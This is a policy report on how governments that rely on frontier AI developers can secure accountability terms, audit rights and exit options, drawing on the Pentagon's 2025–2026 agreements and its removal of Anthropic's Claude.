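# How governments that depend on AI firms can hold them to account without losing innovation or access

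## What governments need from AI firms, and what accountability would mean

Governments now do part of their defence, intelligence and civil work with artificial intelligence (AI) models that a few private firms build and control. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models, and the firm that trains a model is its developer. Leading American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Governments depend on these firms in that they would bear a loss if a supplier withdrew or if they had to replace it. They also make the laws that the firms must obey, so a government, as *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) puts it, "regulates the companies it also depends on for its operations". The question is how such a government can hold the firms to account without holding back innovation or losing access to the best models.

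The two roles have clashed most openly in the United States, at the Department of Defense (the Pentagon). Under a 2025 executive order, it also calls itself the Department of War, although officially changing the name would take an act of Congress (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

### What governments buy, and why they rarely build it

Chat assistants, which answer questions and draft text in conversation, are the most familiar purchase. In December 2025 the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, a portal for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It first offered Google's Gemini, then added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026, all for sensitive but unclassified work. Over 1.3 million people had used the portal by the start of May, according to the Reuters report in Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches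 Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. Civil agencies buy similar products. OpenAI says more than one million government employees have access to ChatGPT. It gives the example of Georgia's Department of Revenue, which it says cut the time needed to digitise a tax form from as much as two weeks to 15 minutes. The British government has Consult, a tool that uses an OpenAI model to sort responses to public consultations, according to *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, a review of such purchases by the campaign group Privacy International.

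Coding agents write and alter software with little supervision. Goodwin and Salem (2026) point out in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?* that code written by Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, is hard to distinguish from code a person wrote once it is in use. An agency therefore cannot easily list where it relies on the agent.

On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, for its classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). Oracle soon joined the arrangement, which covers some of the military's most sensitive systems, according to Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies*.

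Governments also get AI models through other firms' software. Goodwin and Salem name three such routes for Anthropic's Claude models alone: Palantir built Claude into its own platforms, Microsoft into its Copilot assistant, and Amazon into Bedrock, a cloud service that gives customers access to models. An agency that buys one of these products may have no agreement with the model's developer.

The sums are large but hard to measure. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) found 1,743 US federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under these contracts, which had a potential value of $91.8 billion, 98.9 per cent of it from the Pentagon. This search misses AI models included in ordinary software and catches contracts that mention AI only in passing.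 Potential value is also a ceiling rather than actual spending, so the figures are better evidence of the direction of spending than of its size.

Governments rarely train such models themselves because of the cost. Privacy International points to computing power and data centres that only the larger providers can afford. The Pentagon also has a policy of buying, which it calls a "commercial-first" approach. When states do build their own tools, they mostly build them on top of existing models. The British government's AI incubator writes its own tools, but some of these may use a developer's model in the background. The European Union is trying to go further with InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €200 billion that includes four large facilities for training complex models, partly to avoid relying on American firms.

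Besides a licence, a buyer of frontier AI therefore needs the next model when the current one falls behind, engineers who can adapt the model to the buyer's work, and reliable knowledge of what the model will do.

### The Pentagon's agreements of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes for both "warfighting" and "enterprise" (administrative) uses. OpenAI had received its award a month earlier (Department of War, *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025*, 2025). All four awards were other transaction agreements, a US form of agreement for research or prototypes that falls outside the standard federal procurement rules.

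At signing, the Pentagon committed far less than the $200 million ceiling on each agreement, which has misled many readers. Each firm received a commitment of $1,999,998, one per cent of the ceiling, according to the June notice and the Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025). OpenAI's total was still $2.0 million on 31 March 2026, with the end date moved to June 2027, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the public award record. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. The full $200 million would be about 0.04 per cent of that. Any hold these agreements gave the Pentagon over the developers probably came less from the money than from the prospect of more work and the standing that a government customer confers.

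For over a year outsiders knew little beyond the announcements. In July 2025 the House Armed Services Committee adopted an amendment directing the Pentagon to brief it on the awards by 1 January 2026, according to ML Strategies' *AI Implications in Senate and House Committees’ Versions of FY 2026 NDAA*. The public learned more only after a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act produced more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that all four agreements provide for two-way exchange of information between the Pentagon and the developer. The prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks.

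Even the released pages leave basic terms in doubt. One version of OpenAI's agreement called for a model with "minimal refusal rates", one that would seldom turn down a military request. OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the executed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, as Biddle (2026) recounts in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

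### Reliance on private models and democratic control

In early 2026 the Pentagon sought the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the firm a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier's products from covered government work, and Anthropic sued. Goodwin and Salem, of the Center for Progressive Reform, think the legal fight obscures a more serious problem: relying on private models moves decisions out of democratic control.

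Their argument starts with the career civil servants whom AI replaces. These staff can notice an unlawful order and resist or report it, but a system that automates a whole process removes them from it. AI also differs from earlier purchases such as tanks, which still need someone to decide where to send them. Agencies buy AI to supply "intelligence" in general, and people tend to trust its recommendations even when they know it may be wrong. Agencies delegate a little more at a time, until the policy that matters is the way they have configured their tools, which they settle in procurement. When a US agency makes a rule, the law generally requires it to publish a proposal and take public comment, and career staff do most of the work. Procurement has few of these safeguards, and political appointees can dominate it. As a result, a cabinet secretary and a few executives end up making choices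 that would once have gone through Congress or public rulemaking.

The evidence on procurement supports them, since the public waited more than a year, and needed a court case, to read even redacted terms. Their further claim that a single company can destabilise critical functions looks weaker after the summer of 2026. The Pentagon had agreements with other developers within about two months of the designation, and by September it was close to moving all its classified work off Claude, as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. It still depended on a small group of firms, but less on any one of them. That it could replace a developer so quickly also shows that one developer's refusal protects people very little, because others will accept the terms. This strengthens Goodwin and Salem's case for statutory limits.

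Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth likened Anthropic's conditions to "Boeing giving us airplanes and telling us who we can shoot at". He agrees with Goodwin and Salem that a supplier should not set military policy, but his department claims that power for itself within existing law, while Goodwin and Salem want Congress to decide.

### Accountability and durability

A firm is accountable to a government when it must give information about its conduct and its models, somebody judges that information against a standard, and a failure has consequences for the firm. All three are necessary. If the firm doesn't have to give information, the government must take its word that it meets the standard, and any penalty is arbitrary if there is no standard to judge by. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term "answerability" for cases where a firm must explain itself but may face no consequences. They argue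 that accountability requires an explanation that can lead to correction, remedy, institutional change or a sanction.

The July 2025 agreements illustrate the gap. They called for the developers to supply "risk forecasting", meaning predictions of the dangers that their own future models might pose. This information is useful because the developers know most about what they are about to release. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects that a firm reporting on the risks of its own products has a conflict of interest. In AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, she calls for independent assessment instead. A government can agree that firms should not judge their own products and still want their forecasts.

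Much of the contract language that has drawn public attention restrains the state rather than the firm. In 2025 OpenAI announced that every Pentagon use of its models had to comply with its usage policies. In March 2026 it added a term to its Pentagon deal under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Such terms may protect citizens, but they give the government no leverage over OpenAI.

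Oversight is durable if it survives both the end of a contract and a change of government. A contractual duty normally lapses with the contract unless the parties agree otherwise, and they can rewrite it sooner. OpenAI and the Pentagon added the surveillance term within days of announcing their deal, and could remove it as quickly if both agreed. An internal policy may outlast many contracts, but a new minister can revoke it. Rosenbacke and colleagues rank publication by the firm lowest, contract next and law highest, and write that law "makes these arrangements stick". A statute can bind a developer whether or not it sells to the state, and a new government needs the legislature's consent to repeal it.

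### When a government uses its power for political ends

A state can use its power over a firm to control that firm for political ends, and this may look like oversight. The three parts of accountability help distinguish the two: a standard that the firm could have known beforehand and that also applies to its competitors, evidence of a breach, and a proportionate consequence.

The designation of Anthropic does badly on this comparison. The Pentagon was entitled to stop buying from a supplier whose terms it disliked, but the designation also extended to the Pentagon's contractors. Goodwin and Salem observe that the government gave itself six months to phase the products out, which is hard to reconcile with an urgent threat. President Trump said in April 2026 that Anthropic was "shaping up", and Hegseth later called its chief executive an "ideological lunatic". Both remarks are about the firm's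 attitude and don't identify a duty it broke. Vincent reports that in late August 2026 a federal district judge ruled that the designation and related actions were "illegal and baseless".

The request for "minimal refusal rates" is less clear-cut. A military buyer has good reason to want a model that carries out lawful tasks, but this term specifies how the product should behave, and it would make the developer more obedient without making it more accountable.

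### Two meanings of innovation

A rule can affect how fast firms improve their models without affecting the state's access to the improvements, and vice versa. Warnings that oversight will harm innovation conflate the two. After the Pentagon barred Claude, Anthropic still released Mythos, a more capable model. Pentagon staff lost out, and some told Reuters that they were reluctant to give up tools they considered better than the alternatives. By contrast, a law that delayed every new model by a month would slow the firms but leave the state no worse placed than any other customer.

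Some delay in access comes from the government's own procedures, not from conditions on developers. New suppliers used to wait 18 months or longer for the Pentagon to bring them onto its secret and top-secret systems. After the break with Anthropic, newer entrants told Reuters that the wait had fallen to less than three months.

### Purchasing, legislation and the case against conditions

People who accept the need for oversight disagree about where it should come from. The main argument for using the government's buying power is speed. An agency can put a condition into its next agreement, while Congress was "far from passing" limits on military AI in April 2026, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Even Privacy International, which distrusts these partnerships, asks for contract terms that protect personal data and let a government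 switch suppliers. Buying centrally could give the US government more leverage, since the General Services Administration already negotiates AI discounts for all federal agencies.

Those who prefer legislation reply that private bargaining produces uneven rules with gaps. A contract that forbids only unlawful surveillance still allows any surveillance the law fails to prohibit. For example, US authorities may lawfully buy personal data from brokers, as Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology points out in Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026). The term OpenAI added did cover commercially acquired data, which shows how quickly a contract can respond, but it applied to one supplier and only to "deliberate" tracking. Weeks later Google accepted "all lawful use" and reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's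 request. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because basic facts about military AI are often hidden from Congress as well as the public, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

A third camp holds that conditions of either kind mainly slow the government's own adoption of AI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aims to remove regulations and contracting practices that the administration believes hinder AI. Denford and colleagues read the growth in federal contracts as support for this approach. Agencies are buying more, but that doesn't show that oversight conditions had been holding them back, and the Pentagon's shorter clearance times suggest that at least part of the delay had other causes. The concern is still reasonable for a small agency with few lawyers, where each extra contract term takes up staff time.

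Legislatures can also set the terms of government purchases by law. Section 889 of the 2019 National Defense Authorization Act restricts what federal agencies may buy from certain Chinese companies, and the agencies in charge of procurement wrote the detailed rules. Goodwin and Salem propose the same method for military AI. Such a statute gives every contracting officer the same minimum terms, so no agency has to negotiate for them with a developer whose models it already needs.

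## Measuring how dependent the government is

Until Congress passes a statute of that kind, each agency has to bargain for its own terms. The terms it can get depend on its outside option, the best it can do if the talks fail. For most agencies, that means moving the work to another developer's model. An agency that hasn't estimated the cost of moving can't tell which demands it can risk insisting on. The developer may already have a fair idea of that cost, since it can see how heavily the agency uses its model.

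### Listing the systems and pricing their replacement

Measuring dependence starts with a list of every system that uses the model. An agency's contract files show what it bought directly from the developer, but often not which models run inside other firms' products. To find those, the agency has to ask its suppliers. After the Pentagon decided to remove Anthropic's products, it ordered its contractors to assess and report their reliance on them, according to the Reuters report in Military Times. It is better to ask before a dispute. In ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, Charles Radclyffe, who runs the software firm EA Global AI, suggests that companies ask which other firms a supplier depends on, how it delivers the model, and how much notice it gives before a major change. These questions would suit an agency equally well.

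Suppliers can't always say what their software contains. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Reuters that contractors might struggle to show that their software contains no open-source code originating from Anthropic (Newsmax, 2026). Such code matters less for measuring dependence than for enforcing a ban, because code a model has already written keeps running if the developer withdraws, whereas a system that sends each query to the model stops working. The list should record these two kinds of use separately. It should also record the contract under which a contractor uses the model, because a restriction may cover only part of the contractor's business. Anthropic, for example, maintains that its designation applies only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

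The agency then estimates how long it would take to rebuild each system that calls the model. Replacing the model may be quick, but most of the work is in rebuilding the prompts, workflows (series of automated tasks) and agents built around it. Staff often make these themselves, so the central IT office may have no record of them.

A rebuilt system on a protected network needs a new security approval. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that this recertification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. This is one contractor's estimate, but it suggests that the approval can take longer than the engineering.

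The loss of quality in the meantime is the hardest part to estimate, because users disagree about which model is better. One Pentagon IT contractor told Reuters that Claude "is the best" and that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Michael was defending his own department's decision to switch, and the contractor had seen the switch undo his customers' progress. An agency would learn more by running a sample of its real tasks on both models and comparing errors and staff time.

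The test should cover the whole system, including the software around the model. An official told Vincent that with Claude at home they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government computers. The official attributed the difference to missing features. They couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil or connect the model to their inbox, and a better model would not have fixed either problem.

Lost staff time is easy to convert into money. If 1,000 analysts each lose two hours a week for 50 weeks, and an hour costs the agency $100, the loss is $10 million a year. Harm to an operation is much harder to price, and an agency may do better to list the systems whose loss would cause such harm separately than to invent a figure.

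### Hold-up

These costs are usually low when an agency signs its first contract and rise as it uses the model. The economist Oliver Williamson explained why in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). Several suppliers compete for the first contract. The buyer and the winner then invest in things that are worth much less outside their relationship, such as staff training and tailored software. When the contract comes up for renewal, the other bidders can no longer compete on equal terms. Williamson called this change from many possible partners to one the "fundamental transformation".

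A party that knows the other has made such investments can demand better terms, up to the point where the other would rather leave. Economists call this hold-up. A complete contract would prevent it, but nobody can foresee everything a contract will need to settle. The parties therefore have to renegotiate, and the one with more to lose has the weaker position. A government is better off securing the terms it cares about most before its staff build their work around a model.

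In July 2025 the Pentagon had agreements with four developers. By March 2026 Anthropic was the only one with models running on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Michael has since called it a mistake to rely on one model, whatever the merits of the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals.

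The Pentagon pressed Anthropic for wider rights after the firm had become established on its networks, so it would be too simple to say that Anthropic held the Pentagon up. Developers are also exposed to hold-up, because a firm that adapts a model to classified work and obtains clearances for its engineers has invested in something that only the state will buy.

### A worked example

Suppose an agency wants an audit right, which is a legal right to inspect a developer's records, systems or models to check its claims. The agency values this right at $30 million (all figures here are illustrative). Its current supplier refuses to grant it, but another would. The cost of leaving the current supplier is the yearly loss of quality multiplied by the number of years it lasts, plus the switching cost, the one-off cost of moving the work.

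| | One supplier, tailored workflows | Portable workflows, second accredited supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of quality per year | $10 million | $3 million |
| Loss over three years | $30 million | $9 million |
| Switching cost | $40 million | $10 million |
| **Cost of leaving** | **$70 million** | **$19 million** |
| Value of the audit right | $30 million | $30 million |
| Net result of leaving | loss of $40 million | gain of $11 million |

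With one supplier, leaving would cost the agency $70 million and gain it something worth $30 million, so a developer that can roughly estimate these figures will ignore its threat to leave. The developer could even impose new terms that cost the agency almost $70 million before leaving became cheaper. Leaving costs $19 million if a second supplier already has security approval and the agency's workflows are portable, meaning another supplier's model can run them without much rebuilding. The threat is then credible because leaving costs less than the $30 million gain.

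Either improvement alone might not be enough, because leaving could still cost more than $30 million. If portability cut the switching cost to $10 million but the second supplier's model was still $10 million a year worse, leaving would cost $40 million. If that model was nearly as good but switching still cost $40 million, leaving would cost $49 million.

The estimates don't need to be very accurate. The first threat would still be empty if leaving cost half the estimate, and the second would still be credible if leaving cost 50% more than estimated. If the developer gives in, the agency gains the full $30 million and can justify spending up to that amount on preparing to leave, but if the agency has to carry out the threat, it gains only $11 million.

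Even if an agency credibly threatens to withdraw its business, the developer will grant the audit right only if losing that business would be worse for it than submitting to the audit.

### The removal of Claude from Pentagon systems

The Pentagon has carried out such a threat, so its experience indicates how long leaving takes. On 27 February 2026 Hegseth gave his department six months to stop using Anthropic's products. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. According to a CBS News source, the Pentagon was soon using Claude in the war, mainly to sift and summarise intelligence reports. Hegseth had therefore ordered the replacement just when the loss of quality would matter most.

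Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, issued instructions for carrying out the decision in a memo dated 6 March. Commanders had 180 days, until 2 September, to remove the products, giving priority to critical systems such as those for nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, which had to certify by the same deadline that they had complied. Only Davies could grant exemptions. She would consider them only for "mission-critical activities" with "no viable alternative", and the unit asking had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. Turner predicted "a flurry of waiver requests". Any agency can apply Davies's test before it negotiates, because its threat to leave is weakest for the systems that would qualify for an exemption.

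On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving the operations in Iran to other models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

Users told Reuters that quality had fallen. Staff who had used Claude to query large data sets went back to doing some of that work by hand in Microsoft Excel. Developers lost Claude Code, which they had used widely, and faced losing the agents they had built to search data. Some staff deliberately delayed the change. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, hoping that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. People who expect a ban to end have little reason to rebuild their work, so an estimate of how long switching takes will be too short if it assumes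 full cooperation.

Palantir's Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, was one of the hardest cases. According to one of Reuters' sources, Palantir had used Claude Code to build many of its prompts and workflows, so it had to replace the model and rebuild parts of the software. The Pentagon depended on Palantir's engineers for this work.

Accounts differ on when Palantir finished moving Maven off Claude. Michael said on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", and that about 90 per cent of the transition on classified systems was complete. Several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the Pentagon was still using Claude in late September for intelligence analysis and in operations against Iran, and multiple sources described it as embedded in Maven. Palantir may have moved the main workflows and left Claude available for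 others, but this is a guess.

On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MyJoyOnline's reprint, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. It gave MeriTalk the same statement. *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, MeriTalk's report, adds that a federal appeals court had upheld one of the two designations against the firm on 25 September. Michael left room for some uses on 20 November, when CNBC asked him whether the Pentagon used Claude at all. "Not for sort of war activities," he replied, nor for supply-chain work or "those things that they refuse to do", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

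If the October statement is right, the removal was completed seven months after the memo, about a month late. The Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows by 15 June, according to its own figure in Fortune (2026), but the rest took longer than everything before it. Lauren Kahn, a former US defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay shows these tools "are not just plug and play".

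Seven months is also much shorter than the 12 to 18 months Saunders estimated for recertification. He may have been too pessimistic, but the Pentagon had also sped up its approval of new suppliers after the break with Anthropic. A civil agency without a cabinet secretary's order should plan on the longer period. Even seven months is too long for a government that needs an answer from its supplier in weeks. The public accounts also don't include the cost of the work users lost.

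### What a developer would lose

Anthropic had little money at stake in its Pentagon agreement. *Anthropic IPO Preview* (AllMind, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the company gave its annual run rate, meaning its current revenue projected over a full year, as $47 billion. The agreement's $200 million ceiling is about 0.4 per cent of that, and the Pentagon had committed only a hundredth of the ceiling at signing. Anthropic's revenue has since grown to $16.8 billion for July through September, or about $200 million every 26 hours, according to the newsletter post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by thezvi.

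Other government work adds little to Anthropic's revenue. The company says contracts with government agencies bring in less than one per cent of the total, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). That figure may leave out agencies that use Claude through a cloud service, since 48 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud providers. Anthropic's five largest customers of any kind brought in about a quarter of revenue in the same period, and none accounted for more than a tenth, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

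The contract's ceiling was a larger share of Anthropic's revenue when the Pentagon signed. It was 4.4 per cent of the company's 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion, about ten times its share of the run rate the following May. The Pentagon therefore became a less important customer while its reliance on Claude was growing. This is another reason to settle conditions in the first agreement, when the buyer's business matters most to the firm and the buyer relies least on its product.

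Developers also need other things from the state, some worth far more to them than its contracts. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could comply in time only by switching the models off for every customer. The restrictions ended on 30 June, according to Harris and Cho's brief for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. An order that cost the firm 1.2 per cent of its third-quarter revenue would exceed the full ceiling of its Pentagon contract. But export control is a crude way to obtain a right to audit, because it takes the models away from customers who have no part in the dispute.

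Export rules also matter for chips. Anthropic relies on advanced chips made in Taiwan and warned investors that trade restrictions could interrupt the supply, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

Electricity and building permits may be the most valuable things an AI firm needs from government. Anthropic has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. Its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, so it needs the data centres running on schedule to cover those payments. However, the government's leverage is less direct than this suggests. Cloud companies build many of the data centres, and in the United States local and state authorities grant most of the permits, so a federal contracting officer controls neither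 the construction nor the permits.

A government can offer AI firms legal certainty as well as withhold it. Anthropic's prospectus lists investigations, selective enforcement of rules and visa decisions among the ways officials could harm the company, according to a Politico report summarised in Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. A developer with such worries might accept regular audits in return for clear rules that apply equally to its rivals. Companies have good legal reasons to list every conceivable risk before selling shares, so the prospectus is better evidence of what Anthropic fears than of how much each risk would harm it.

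The same caution applies to reputational harm. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors government action could cause "significant reputational harm", and that the ban and the designation might lead to material revenue losses. Yet its revenue rose by about 45 per cent from the second quarter to the third, and in November it listed its shares at a value of almost $2 trillion. Harris and Cho found that the government's actions made contractors cautious but also brought a surge in public use of Claude. Anthropic might have grown faster without the dispute, but the damage was not enough to make it give in.

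An agency should estimate separately what it can withhold itself and what the state as a whole controls. The state as a whole controls much more, but most of that power can't properly be used to bargain over one contract. An official who held up an AI developer's building permit because the firm had refused an audit would be using public power in the arbitrary way that accountability is meant to prevent. A legislature can attach a duty to such permits or licences if the duty applies to every developer. Governments outside the United States have fewer of these powers over American developers. They can't restrict what those firms export from the United States, but they control access to their own markets and data centre construction on their own land.

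An agency has more direct control over security clearances and access to classified networks, but their value varies greatly between firms. Anthropic could lose classified work and still grow, because nearly all its customers are elsewhere. Palantir has much more to lose from a dispute with the Pentagon, since it holds Maven-related contracts potentially worth more than $1 billion. A government may have more leverage over the firm that sells it the finished system than over the developer whose model runs inside it.

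## Choosing a purchasing route that reaches the developer

The firm that sells a finished system often can't answer an agency's questions about the model inside it. The purchasing route determines who signs the contract, which rights the state gets by default, which firm it can enforce them against, and whether the agency can question the developer. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the public argument over Anthropic mostly missed this. She writes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* that contractors routinely restrict the government's use of their products, and that how far they can do so depends on the route, the type of contract and the negotiated terms.

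The US government is rewriting its main purchasing rulebook, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Since 2025 agencies have bought under replacement texts called deviations while the formal rules are being revised. The White House budget office, OMB (2026), announced the first proposed rules in June 2026. By September the government had issued eight of the twelve it plans, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). Comments on the September batch closed on 19 October, and the proposals give no date for final rules. An official can therefore easily consult the wrong text. For commercial software, the codified rule is still *12.212 Computer software*, but agencies apply the version at section 12.107.

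### Five routes and their default rights

The table compares the main routes to a frontier model before anyone negotiates extra terms.

| Route | Who signs with the government | Default audit and record access | Whose terms govern | Remedies | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard negotiated FAR contract | Developer or another vendor | Contract records; costs and prices in some contracts | FAR clauses and negotiated terms | Contract Disputes Act; termination; government can order changes | Slowest |
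| Purchase on commercial terms | Developer or another vendor | Contract records, above a value threshold | Vendor's usual licence, within federal law | Contract Disputes Act; correction, price cut or termination | Fast, especially up to $9 million |
| Other transaction agreement | Often the developer | Mostly what the parties negotiate | Negotiated terms | What the parties negotiate | Can take days |
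| Reseller or cloud marketplace | Reseller or cloud company | The seller's contract records | Master agreement and the supplier's licence | Against the seller | Fast under an existing contract |
| Model embedded in a prime contractor's product | Prime contractor | The prime contractor's records | Government's contract with the prime contractor, and the latter's separate deal with the developer | Against the prime contractor | May need no new award |

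Every purchasing route gives the government only narrow access to records by default. In a commercial contract, the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, has that access rather than the buying agency, and it covers records of transactions under the contract. An agency that wants to inspect a model, its training data or its safety tests has to negotiate that access separately.

### Buying on commercial terms

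Most federal AI purchases follow Part 12 of the FAR, which covers commercial products. The current text, *FAR Overhaul*, requires agencies to buy commercial products when these meet their needs. They must take software under the licence that the vendor customarily offers the public, and they generally can't require technical information that other customers don't receive. Agencies therefore start from the vendor's usage policy and have to ask, and often pay, for anything more.

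The standard commercial clause, set out in the Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 12 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2025), lets an agency test the service, demand that the vendor correct faults at no extra charge, and cancel at will. But unless the vendor has given an express warranty, it doesn't owe consequential damages for faults in a product the agency has accepted. If a faulty model led a benefits office to reject valid claims, the office would normally bear the cost of correcting those decisions. Changes to the contract need both parties' written agreement, but a developer can change a model that runs on its own servers without changing the contract.

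In return, the agency can buy faster. For purchases of up to $9 million, it can ask for quotations and issue a purchase order without a formal evaluation plan. For the smallest purchases, staff can use a government charge card, and the rules require no written clauses.

Goodwin and Salem argue in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *FAR from the APA* that this trade is a bad one when AI helps to make law. Their example is SweetREX, a tool that runs mainly on Google's Gemini and that the administration's cost-cutting team used to review more than a thousand sections of federal housing regulations. A court can strike down a rule if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider. An agency can't easily rule that out without knowing how the model was trained, and Part 12 is a poor way to make the developer disclose this. Goodwin and Salem would have agencies buy such systems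 under Part 15, the slower process for negotiated contracts, which gives them the most freedom to ask for training information and audits.

Part 15's procedures alone wouldn't be enough, because commercial purchases above $9 million normally use them already and Part 12 prevails where the two conflict. Whether the agency must accept the vendor's customary licence matters more. The rule requires acceptance only where the licence would "otherwise satisfy the Government's needs", so an agency that has documented why it needs to know about changes to a model can argue that the licence falls short.

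It should make that argument at the first purchase. Under DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12*, in force since February 2026, once the Pentagon has bought an item on commercial terms, it must generally keep buying it on those terms. A contracting officer who disagrees has to ask the head of the contracting activity, a senior purchasing official, for a review.

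The September proposals would loosen the software rule slightly. Wiley reports that agencies could require documentation of changes made to commercial software at government expense. This would cover adaptations the agency paid for, but not the developer's own updates to the underlying model.

### Other transaction agreements

An other transaction agreement avoids these defaults because the FAR doesn't apply to it. The developer often signs directly, as all four did in July 2025, and the agency can ask for access to models, test results and risk forecasts. It is therefore the most promising route for an agency that wants to reach the developer, although only some production work qualifies.

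The drawback is that the agency gets few protections it doesn't ask for. Federal law requires many larger prototype agreements to give the Comptroller General access to records, but the parties have to write most other audit rights themselves. The Contract Disputes Act doesn't apply. Under an ordinary FAR contract, the supplier must normally keep working during a dispute and seek compensation later, which protects an agency that can't do without the model. In an other transaction agreement, the agency has to negotiate that protection.

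Haste makes such omissions more likely. OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated their February 2026 deal in a few days, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called it "rushed". OpenAI didn't disclose what kind of agreement it was, so outsiders can't tell which remedies apply.

### Resellers and embedded models

Agencies often buy through the General Services Administration's Multiple Award Schedule, a set of contracts with terms that the GSA has already negotiated. The ordering agency has little power to change those terms. Agencies are similarly restricted when they add AI to an existing software subscription, because they would have to reopen the whole agreement to get new terms for the AI.

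Agencies may soon have less choice of purchasing route. National Law Review's *RFO Round Two* (2026) reports that a proposed rule would direct them to "required use" contracts designated by the White House procurement office wherever a suitable one exists. The terms negotiated centrally would then matter more. If the GSA obtained a developer's promise to explain changes to its models, many agencies could benefit at once, but an agency ordering under a contract without that promise would struggle to add it.

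When a prime contractor embeds a developer's model in its product, there are at least two agreements, and the government is a party to only one. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) points out that the agreement between the prime contractor and the developer may carry different rights and remedies. The Pentagon had its own agreement with Anthropic and also used Claude through Palantir's Maven. An agency with a direct agreement therefore needs to check whether that agreement covers the same model inside other firms' products.

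### An example: who can explain a change to the model?

Suppose a benefits agency buys a tool from a 200-person firm to summarise medical files. The firm sends each file to a developer's model under standard terms that it accepted by clicking a box. The summaries then start to leave out treatment dates, and the agency's contracting officer wants to know why. Mondaq (2026) uses a similar firm to criticise the GSA's draft AI clause, which would make the seller responsible for the developer's compliance.

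The officer first asks the firm, the only company with a contractual duty to the agency. The firm can check whether it edited its instructions to the model, which version of the model it used, and when the errors began. If it changed nothing, it can report that the model now behaves differently but can't explain why.

So the firm asks the developer, whose engineers may know whether they retrained the model or adjusted a safety filter. The click-through terms probably don't entitle a small customer to that information, and the firm may receive only the public release notes. If it buys the model through a cloud marketplace, its request may have to go through the cloud company.

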